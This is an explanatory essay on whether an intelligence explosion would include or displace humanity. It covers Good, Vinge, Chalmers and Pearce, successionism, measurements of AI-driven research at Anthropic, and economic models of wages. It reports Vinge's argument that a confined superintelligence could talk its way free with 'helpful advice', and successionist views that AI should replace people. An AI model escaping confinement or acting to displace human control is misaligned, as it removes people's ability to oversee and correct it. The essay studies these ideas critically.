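# Posthumanism and the intelligence explosion: would advanced AI include humanity or displace it?

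## What the question is and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Humans would have to start one, but writers disagree about whether humans would still have a part in it afterwards, for how long, what would end that part, and what "having a part" means. Some expect machines to replace humanity, and a few would welcome that. Others expect people to change along with their machines until the difference between them no longer matters.

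AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a gap at least as large as the one between the cleverest human and a mouse. The "singularity" of his title is another name for the intelligence explosion. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or from their technology and is no longer human by present standards, though the philosopher David Roden has a stricter account based on independence from human society. The broad definition covers both someone's heavily altered great-grandchild and a machine that descends from humans only in the sense that they built it. Plenty of confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish the two.

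### Good's argument and Vinge's reply

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He did not spell out a runaway process, but the British mathematician I. J. Good did in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM. Good imagined a machine good enough to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. The result might be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled things, so he thought the important task was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

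The widely cited version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could build a machine better than itself, which could do the same again. Human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

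Good's condition is easy to overlook, and Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before it. It is also odd, because it relies on the machine to teach people how to control it, so they would depend on advice from the thing they hope to restrain. A machine willing to give that advice honestly is already under control in the way that matters most, so the condition nearly assumes the result it is meant to secure. The 1959 lecture more sensibly puts the burden on the designers who choose the machine's aims.

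Good's paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. Late in life he reportedly wanted to change "survival" to "extinction", though the source, You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*, is weak.

Chalmers breaks the argument for an intelligence explosion into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as humans, it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that AI will soon lead to superintelligence. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, loss of interest in continuing, or deliberate prevention stops the process. The speed of the process would depend in particular on how much better each generation of AI is at making the next.

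None of these premises is about what happens to people. Good claimed that human intelligence would fall behind, but people who fall behind in ability do not automatically lose their income, their vote or their lives. The conclusion that much cleverer machines would displace us therefore needs further argument.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He added that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but avoided its worst consequence. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits ...".

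The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because rabbits did not design humans or have any say in what humans want, whereas engineers have some say in what a machine is built to pursue. Vinge's case depends on two other arguments. The first is that confinement would fail. If you were under house arrest and your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, he argues, you would within some years of your own time find a piece of "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. The second is about rules built into the machine's mind. Vinge thinks that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would then favour the dangerous kind. The second argument is better because it doesn't depend on guessing what a superintelligence could get away with. But it assumes that safety greatly reduces ability, which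 Vinge asserts without showing.

Vinge is more specific than Good about what people would lose, and in what order. Before the singularity, as automation reached higher and higher jobs, truly productive work would belong to a smaller and more elite fraction of humanity. Afterwards, outcomes could range from physical extinction to a golden age. The best he could ask for was that "humans themselves would become their own successors". Even then, people who chose to stay unaltered would have no real power, though they could hope for kind treatment and perhaps the *appearance* of being masters over godlike slaves.

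### Three things called posthumanism

The word "posthumanism" refers to at least three bodies of thought with different aims. Ferrando (2013) wrote *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms* partly to distinguish posthumanism from transhumanism.

Critical posthumanism grew out of feminist and literary theory in the 1990s. It criticises the habit of putting "the human" at the centre of everything and ranking the rest of the world below it. Ferrando points out that people ranked one another in the same way: for long periods women, enslaved people and disabled people, among others, did not fully count as human. On this view the posthuman is chiefly a way of thinking that people could adopt now, without implants. Ferrando says explicitly that the primacy of humans should not be replaced by another primacy, such as that of machines.

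Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Some transhumanists hope to change so radically that they become posthuman. Ferrando calls transhumanism "ultra-humanism" because it extends the Enlightenment's faith in reason and progress to the body and brain. She is partisan, since she argues that her own school is more comprehensive, but one of her complaints matters regardless. She objects that transhumanists tend to write about "the human" as if one description fitted everybody, while a large part of the world's population is still occupied with survival. When transhumanists promise that humanity will upgrade itself, it is unclear which humans they mean.

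Successionism is the view that AI may or should replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, describes a family of ideologies that present this replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. These claims can be hard to separate in practice. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile account, quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it, and the roboticist Hans Moravec welcoming AIs as "the children of our minds". The view also has current supporters. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium in New York where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and the organiser told him that most people in the room disagreed.

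Each kind belongs to a different dispute. The dispute about the transhumanist hope is over whether people could keep up with machines by merging with them, which is mostly a matter of engineering and time. The dispute about successionism is over the moral question of whether humanity ought to step aside. Critical posthumanists question whether "humanity" ever named one fixed thing that could continue or stop, so their view bears on what would count as humanity continuing. A critic of the human-centred view can consistently reject both the transhumanist hope and successionism, as Ferrando largely does.

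### What could become of people

Chalmers asks what place humans would have in a world with machines more intelligent than any person, and finds four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Chalmers considers four outcomes for humans: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people live with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side or the other lives in a virtual world. Chalmers expects many to find this unattractive, as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism. Under inferiority, humans and machines interact, but humans are the lesser party. He doubts that this would work, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster, and he thinks it would threaten the significance of human lives even if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. In integration, people become superintelligent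 themselves. They might enhance their brains, or they might make a brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular brain that behaves as the original would, and enhance that. Chalmers prefers this option, but he acknowledges that to match the machines in the long run, people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

He judges the options largely by self-interest, asking which of them someone alive today would want. The list is useful, but its category of inferiority is too broad. It includes both a comfortable population whose wishes the machines respect and one treated more like livestock, and most people would care a great deal about the difference.

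In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce (2020) divides the field another way, into fusion, replacement and co-evolution. In fusion, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, brain implants and then mind uploading erase the distinction between people and machines. In replacement, software improves itself far faster than biology can, and slow human minds become irrelevant unless someone works out how to make AI safe. He thinks Good's argument leads to replacement, at least as later writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Pearce considers both fusion and replacement unlikely. In co-evolution, people use ever-smarter software to edit their own genes and brains, and the improved people devise better editing tools, so human beings are part of the loop of self-improvement. The posthumans who result are humanity's biological descendants.

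Pearce argues that general intelligence cannot be narrower than human intelligence. Humans investigate their own experience as well as mathematics and physics, so a full superintelligence must master all of these. In his view, digital computers cannot master the study of experience because they have none to investigate. A person who looks at a room sees one scene, although separate groups of brain cells register its edges, colours and movements. Pearce does not believe that a collection of separate processors could ever form a single subject in that way, and he conjectures that brains do so through very brief quantum effects. Uploading would fail for the same reason, which would rule out fusion. He describes his proposal for explaining consciousness as "little more than philosophical hand-waving" until someone can run the experiment.

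Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, it does not follow that people are safe from replacement. A machine that feels nothing might do better research, design better weapons and run better companies than any human, and that would be enough to push people aside. Chalmers anticipates this problem and stipulates that intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, means what a system can do, whether or not it is conscious. Pearce offers a partial answer. He argues that to overpower people, a machine would have to perceive and outmanoeuvre them in real time, and he suspects that this too requires a unified mind. He regards humans armed with AI tools as the greater danger. But his reassurance then depends on a limit to what unconscious machines can do, which is a much riskier assumption than one about what they can feel.

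Pearce concedes that improving people through genes and drugs looks too slow to compete with software, but replies that AI would make the editing faster. Perhaps it would, but the same AI would presumably also speed up the improvement of AI.

### Four ways of being included

Chalmers and Pearce both classify futures by the relationship between humans and machines. Their schemes leave out what people would keep, and "inclusion" can mean keeping any of four things.

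Humanity could be included in a future with advanced AI in four senses. People could do useful work, so that the economy or research would go worse without them. They could have power, meaning real influence over what happens. They could receive benefits, such as income, medicine, security and leisure, whoever produces them. And they could have continuity, meaning that they live on, even in a much changed form. Displacement is the loss of inclusion in one or more of these senses, with extinction as the extreme case. Disempowerment is the narrower loss of human influence over what happens, whether or not people survive and prosper.

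In ordinary life, one of these senses can apply without the others. A retired bus driver does no paid work but still benefits from a monthly pension, and she keeps a little power as long as she can vote. If she lost the vote, the pension might continue, but she would have no say if somebody decided to stop it.

Chalmers's four outcomes look different when set against the four senses:

| Outcome | Work | Power | Benefit | Continuity |
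|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None | None | None | None |
| Isolation | Within human society only | Over human affairs, if the machines leave them alone | Little from the machines | Yes, in present form |
| Inferiority | Doubtful | Little or none | Anything from plenty to nothing | Yes, in present form |
| Integration | Yes, for those who change | Possible | Likely | Only if the changed being is still the same person |

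Good's 1959 utopia, where nobody needs to work and machines serve human beings, belongs at the most generous end of the inferiority row, as does Vinge's scenario in which the humans who stay behind are treated well. People who care mainly about benefit could gladly accept either outcome, but those who care about power would call both a defeat. The two groups could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether humanity had been included.

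Different people could also end up in different rows. Some might integrate while their neighbours could not afford to, or did not want to, and the neighbours would then be inferior to former humans as well as to machines. The outcomes could also happen in sequence. A researcher might work alongside AI for ten years, live well on its output for another thirty, and leave grandchildren with no say in anything.

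## How an intelligence explosion would work, and the human share of the research

How many years such a researcher has depends on how quickly AI takes over the work of improving AI. Good imagined this as a single event, in which one machine becomes better than people at designing machines and people stop doing the work. At AI companies the change is more gradual, with models doing a growing share of the research and people doing the rest.

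The feedback loop starts when a company trains a model that helps with the research behind its successor by writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. When that research turns up a better way to train or run models, the company uses the discovery to build a more capable model, or to run more copies of the old one on the same chips. The next round of research then has more or better AI working on it. All of this already happens. People disagree about whether each round will come sooner than the last, and how much of each round has to wait for a person.

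### Three loops at three speeds

Forethought, a research institute in Oxford that studies the effects of AI, distinguishes a software loop, a chip loop and an industrial loop.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods. This loop is the fastest because nobody has to build anything. A company can adopt a more efficient algorithm within days and train a new model within months. In the chip loop, AI designs better chips for AI. However quickly it designs a chip, a factory still has to make and test it, so each cycle takes a year or more. In the industrial loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, power stations and robots. A chip factory currently takes several years to build, so this loop would start slowly. It could speed up later because robots that build robots don't have to wait for a new generation of workers to grow up.

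In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They treat the industrial explosion separately from the explosion in AI capabilities. The distinction matters for people because a software explosion could make human AI researchers redundant while electricians were still in great demand.

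### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power, or "compute". If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that compute stays fixed. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, by the definition of *r*. But each doubling also lets the same compute run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. When *r* is 1, this ratio is 1 and the doublings arrive at a steady pace. When *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems,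 and each doubling takes less time than the last. When *r* is below 1, they don't fully make up for them, and each doubling takes longer.

If the first doubling takes six months, the arithmetic goes like this:

| r | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | About 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | A little over 3 years |
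| 2 | 4.2 months | Under 2 years |

Progress technically accelerates if *r* is even slightly above 1, but the result at 1.2 is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. No real process would follow the table forever, because software can only get so efficient and *r* should fall as researchers use up the good ideas.

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast algorithms improved in a field such as computer vision with how fast the total work put into them grew. If the work doubled five times while efficiency doubled six times, *r* was 1.2. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, such estimates suggest a good chance that *r* is above 1, though it could be below. Tom Davidson of Forethought and a colleague put the starting value at around 1.2 in 2025, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each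 doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before, and there would be no explosion. 80,000 Hours reports that Davidson's overall estimate, from March 2025, was that three years of AI progress would most likely happen in one, and possibly as many as ten.

The range extends well above and below 1, so it leaves the question open. In the historical data, the numbers of researchers and computers also grew at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the progress to credit to each. This matters because an AI company in a software explosion would have far more researchers without necessarily having more computers.

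### The people who remain set the pace

The table assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, a simple formula limits how much the whole can speed up. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it *s* times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. The fraction *f* is a share of the time the work used to take. If AI takes over 90 days' worth of a 100-day project and finishes it instantly, ten days of human work remain. The project then goes ten times faster, and making the AI faster can't speed it up further. The maximum speedup is 1.35 times when *f* is 0.26 and 100 times when *f* is 0.99. Real machines are not instant, so the actual speedup is smaller. If the AI is only ten times faster than people, even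 an *f* of 0.99 makes the project only about nine times faster.

The people who remain therefore set the pace. As long as nobody else can do their part, the company has good reason to keep them and pay them well, because every hour they save shortens the whole project by an hour. But the company also has more reason to replace them as AI does more of the work. When AI does 26% of the work, handing over one more percentage point only raises the maximum speedup from 1.35 to 1.37 times. When AI does 99%, handing over half of the remaining point raises it from 100 to 200 times.

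The Decoder reports that Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, already writes over 90% of the company's code, and that human code review has become the new bottleneck. The formula counts only the time that review takes, so it doesn't distinguish a reviewer who catches serious mistakes from one who merely causes delay. But a reviewer who can reject a change has both a job and some power over what the AI does. If a company removes its reviewers to go faster, people lose inclusion in both senses.

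### How much of the research AI does now

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget). Claude led this work under human supervision, so the figure does not mean that 26% of the research ran without people. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate.

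METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced an outside measurement two months later. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about fifteen times and gone through internal data. They used an index that combines many benchmark scores, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

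These numbers are less solid than they look. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 is barely an acceleration. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. The evidence for crediting AI with most of the acceleration is also largely hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR took no payment and had far better access than outsiders usually get, so its judgement deserves considerable weight, but other outsiders cannot check it.

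The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. If Claude led only 26% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1.35 times, even if people were no longer involved in that share at all. That is well short of the near doubling in the rate of progress attributed to AI.

AI must also greatly speed up the work that people lead. Cotra (2026) estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods, and training compute did not start growing faster. So to double the pace of overall progress, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because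 faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, the speed-up needed today is higher, and she estimates it at roughly ten times.

Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold overall speed-up would require the 74% of the work that Claude doesn't lead to go more than seven times as fast as before, even if the 26% it now leads took no time. Anthropic's staff do informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

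The twelvefold figure is a group of people's impression of their own productivity, so it deserves some suspicion. In a trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI appears to speed developers up, but by then the trial method had become unreliable, partly because developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

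Other estimates of the required speed-up are lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would double overall progress, and puts the requirement in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eightfold. Anthropic had earlier suggested a figure closer to fortyfold. Because these estimates vary so widely, METR's twofold figure for overall progress does not show precisely how much faster the researchers are working, let alone how many of them the company could spare.

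More direct tests measure what AI can do without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than choosing what to investigate. Anthropic came closer to testing this second skill by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

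That result matters more for the human share of the research than any amount of code does. If people stay involved because they have better judgement about what to try, a model that usually chooses the better next step removes that reason. But a next step is a small decision, and people still contributed something important. Bot Mutiny reports from METR's assessment that, as of October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers spoke of "signs of life".

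### How long that might last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI research accelerates into superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Events ran behind the scenario for a while. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a July update raised the figure to about 75%.

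Within a week of METR publishing its assessment, the group brought its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's numbers as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

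A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world with no AI. It could still do better with both, so its human researchers might be worth keeping after the milestone. In the formula, *f* might then be 0.9 rather than 1. The forecast dates for the milestone do not establish how long people would stay useful afterward.

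The forecasters estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Staff reports of their own speed-up give mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's 1.7-fold figure, or later if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May.

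The agreement is less impressive than it seems, because most of these methods rely on recent data from the same company. The group's model had also performed badly. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave a probability of under 4% to so large an acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and don't yet know what went wrong. After that failure, the model is not a reliable guide to the next twelve months, although its error was to underestimate the acceleration.

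Other forecasters also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) Since progress has repeatedly been faster than expected, it would be odd to assume that it will now be slower. The 2027 dates are plausible, and anyone planning a career in AI research should take them seriously, but they are extrapolations from about one year of data.

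### Objections to the explosion itself

One objection is that research needs things intelligence cannot supply, chiefly compute, experiments and data. If a thousand brilliant researchers shared one computer, they would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

This objection has become somewhat stronger since METR's report. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experimental compute is a different input. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Once he counts the growth in experimental compute, AI's share of the acceleration drops from METR's 80% to below half.

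This is partly a dispute about how to assign credit, since the company may have bought the extra compute *because* AI made its researchers faster. But it matters for the theory, because in that model doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises research output by only about 46%. A value of *r* measured while labour and compute grew together would then have to exceed roughly 1.8, instead of 1, before software alone could accelerate. Davidson's central estimate of 1.2 is below that threshold, although it is for researchers' work alone and so may already allow for some of the problem. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which strengthens the case for acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, the software loop can still speed up, but it depends on the slower chip loop much earlier than its proponents expected.

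Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. This is weak evidence against a stall, because a curve that will eventually level off looks much like an exponential early on.

The objection about data is harder to make precise. Models can generate their own training data for tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as code or mathematics. They have much less to learn from when success takes months to show or only an experienced person can recognise it. METR's figures concern well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own daily work. None met its standard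 for an employee. Some human work may therefore last longer than the benchmark trends imply, because it is hard to say what doing it well involves.

The acceleration could also come from a new kind of model rather than a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. This explanation fits that speed-up better than the later one METR found, because reasoning models were already on sale well before October 2025, when METR's faster period begins.

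Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, raised a more philosophical doubt in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He distinguishes faster thinking from better thinking. If a society of minds inside a computer ran a thousand times faster, along with its surroundings, its members would notice no difference. Outsiders would see rapid activity that they eventually could not follow. Hutter doubts that this should be called an intelligence explosion, and he takes seriously the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit.

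The recent evidence is mostly about speed. Cotra describes the tenfold uplift as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, which is close to Hutter's picture. The improvement in choosing next steps suggests some gain in quality too. The distinction between speed and quality matters less for the human share of the research than for the theory of intelligence. A machine that thinks no better than a good human researcher, but a thousand times faster and for less money, would still take the researcher's job. In Vinge's example, jailers have similar trouble confining a prisoner who only thinks faster than they do.

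The last objection was that, sixty years after Good, nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement, and that existing models were narrow products of statistical training. The first claim is harder to defend now than when a sceptic made it in November 2025. By METR's estimate, AI now causes most of the acceleration at one leading company, and even on Tadepalli's lower figure its share is substantial. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

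Only the "sustained" part of the objection holds up. The observed loop depends on people at every step, and it has run fast for about a year. By Cotra's reasoning, even keeping progress at twice the old rate over the next year or so would require AI to do a growing share of the research, because the problems get harder while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. If progress rises to three or four times the old rate without a matching surge in new chips, *r* is probably above 1, and the human share will be shrinking quickly.

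## Why people could be carried along for a time

People can be well paid even as their share of the work shrinks. The people still doing research at an AI company limit how fast it goes, so each of them becomes more valuable as the machines get faster. The same could happen across the whole economy. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that people and machines together produce more than machines alone. While it lasts, better machines can raise people's pay.

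People could complement machines in tasks that machines still do badly, in physical work, and in judgements whose results are hard to check. They could also remain involved because machines are in short supply or because law and custom keep them there. Each of these would end for a different reason.

### A wage that doubles and then collapses

Suppose laboratories sell test reports on new materials for $1,000 each. Every report takes ten hours of analysis and ten hours of bench work, and extra analysis can't make up for missing bench work. Workers can do either job. If we ignore equipment costs, competition between laboratories sets everyone's wage at $50 an hour.

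AI then learns to do the analysis for $1 an hour. The analysis for a report now costs $10, and if customers still pay $1,000, a laboratory has $990 left for ten hours of bench work. Laboratories that want to produce more reports have to outbid one another for technicians, so the wage rises towards $99 an hour. It rises because technicians are the only input still in short supply, even though they are no better at their job than before.

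Later, someone builds a robot that does bench work for $60 an hour. No laboratory will pay a person more than that, so the wage drops to $60. When the robot's cost falls to $5 an hour, the wage does too.

| Stage | Analysis, per hour | Bench work, per hour (the technician's wage) | Price of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | $50 | $50 | $1,000 |
| AI does the analysis | $1 | $99 | $1,000 |
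| A robot can do bench work for $60 | $1 | $60 | $610 |
| The robot's cost falls to $5 | $1 | $5 | $60 |

The doubling depends on customers continuing to pay $1,000. Analysts who lose their jobs can become technicians, which lets laboratories produce up to twice as many reports and pushes the price down. If the price drops below $510, technicians earn less than they did before AI, even though nobody has built the robot yet. The boom is therefore biggest where customers want much more of the product and new workers take years to train.

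In the last row, the technician earns a tenth of her old pay, but a report costs only $60, so an hour's work buys a twelfth of a report instead of a twentieth. She is better off if everything she buys has become cheaper to the same degree, but if her rent has stayed the same, she can't pay it.

### Two models of the whole economy

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply a similar argument to an entire economy. They assume that all work breaks down into tiny, unchanging tasks that require different amounts of computing for a machine to do. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks, while only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, as in the laboratory, but less strictly, so plenty of one makes up poorly for a lack of another.

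In this model, if the stock of capital is fixed, automation first raises wages and then lowers them, and the fall comes before machines can do every task. Labour is scarce only while there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each human one. As automation advances, capital spreads over more tasks and people crowd into fewer. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of the tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85%. By the time machines do 91%, workers earn what they would have earned with no automation, because too many people are competing to do the 9% of tasks that only people can do.

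Building more capital pushes wages back up by making labour scarce again. The outcome therefore depends on whether automation or investment moves faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise indefinitely, while output grows about 2% a year |
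| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail that stays human | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Labour's share of income starts at 66% in all four scenarios. It falls slightly under business as usual. Once machines can do everything, it falls towards zero because capital keeps growing while the workforce doesn't.

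The 20 and 5 years are illustrative and come from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 guess about when AGI would arrive. Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If AI speeds up research as well as production, productivity rises and wages can grow again after their collapse. If the economy depends on a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when some tasks always need people. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two extensions, so their model doesn't show how well a worker would live in the long run.

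In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo starts from the stronger assumptions that machines can do any work people do, given enough computing, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. He concludes that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but that people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves because replacing them there isn't worth the computing.

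Wages in bottleneck work then settle at the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, as the technician's wage settled at the cost of the robot. Wages in the supplementary work that people keep are lower still, because otherwise someone would automate it. Labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. All human brains together would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total computing power.

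Restrepo nevertheless expects workers as a group to earn more than they did before AGI. He argues that people could always wall off a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy has to offer them at least as much. The technician who can buy a twelfth of a report instead of a twentieth is a small example of this. But the argument holds only if nothing besides labour and computing is scarce. If people in the zone also need land and energy, they have to outbid the owners of machines for them. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of both. That is easier to believe about energy than about land. His result also concerns total wages, which can rise while many workers lose heavily.

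The two papers differ mainly on whether some essential tasks will always need people. Korinek and Suh leave that open, and wages can grow forever if some tasks do. Restrepo assumes that none will. If machines can do everything, labour's share of income vanishes in both papers, and the remaining question for workers is how hard the transition will be.

Restrepo expects a fairly smooth transition if computing is the limiting factor. Machines then take over a task only when there is enough computing to spare, and total wages rise as this happens. If computing is plentiful and know-how is scarce, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Pay drops overnight for workers whose last remaining task it automates, while others briefly earn a large premium. A software explosion would probably resemble this second case, because every gain in efficiency also lets existing chips do more.

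### Comparative advantage

Optimists often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its lead is bigger in some things than in others.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 designs or 10 repairs, while a person can make one design or one repair. Each repair the machine makes means ten fewer designs, while each repair the person makes means only one fewer. The machine's owner therefore does better to keep it on designs and pay the person to do repairs.

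This reasoning is correct, but comparative advantage guarantees only that people have something to sell, not what they will be paid for it. An hour of the person's repairs saves a tenth of an hour of machine time, so the owner will pay at most a tenth of what a machine-hour costs. That is $20 if a machine-hour costs $200, but 20 cents if it costs $2, which is too little to live on.

Restrepo adds that the division of labour would break down. If machines only designed and people only repaired, the number of designs would grow every year while the number of repairs stayed the same. An economy that needs both could not keep growing that way, so machines would have to do repairs too. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of trade. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large one can produce both goods, and its costs then set both prices.

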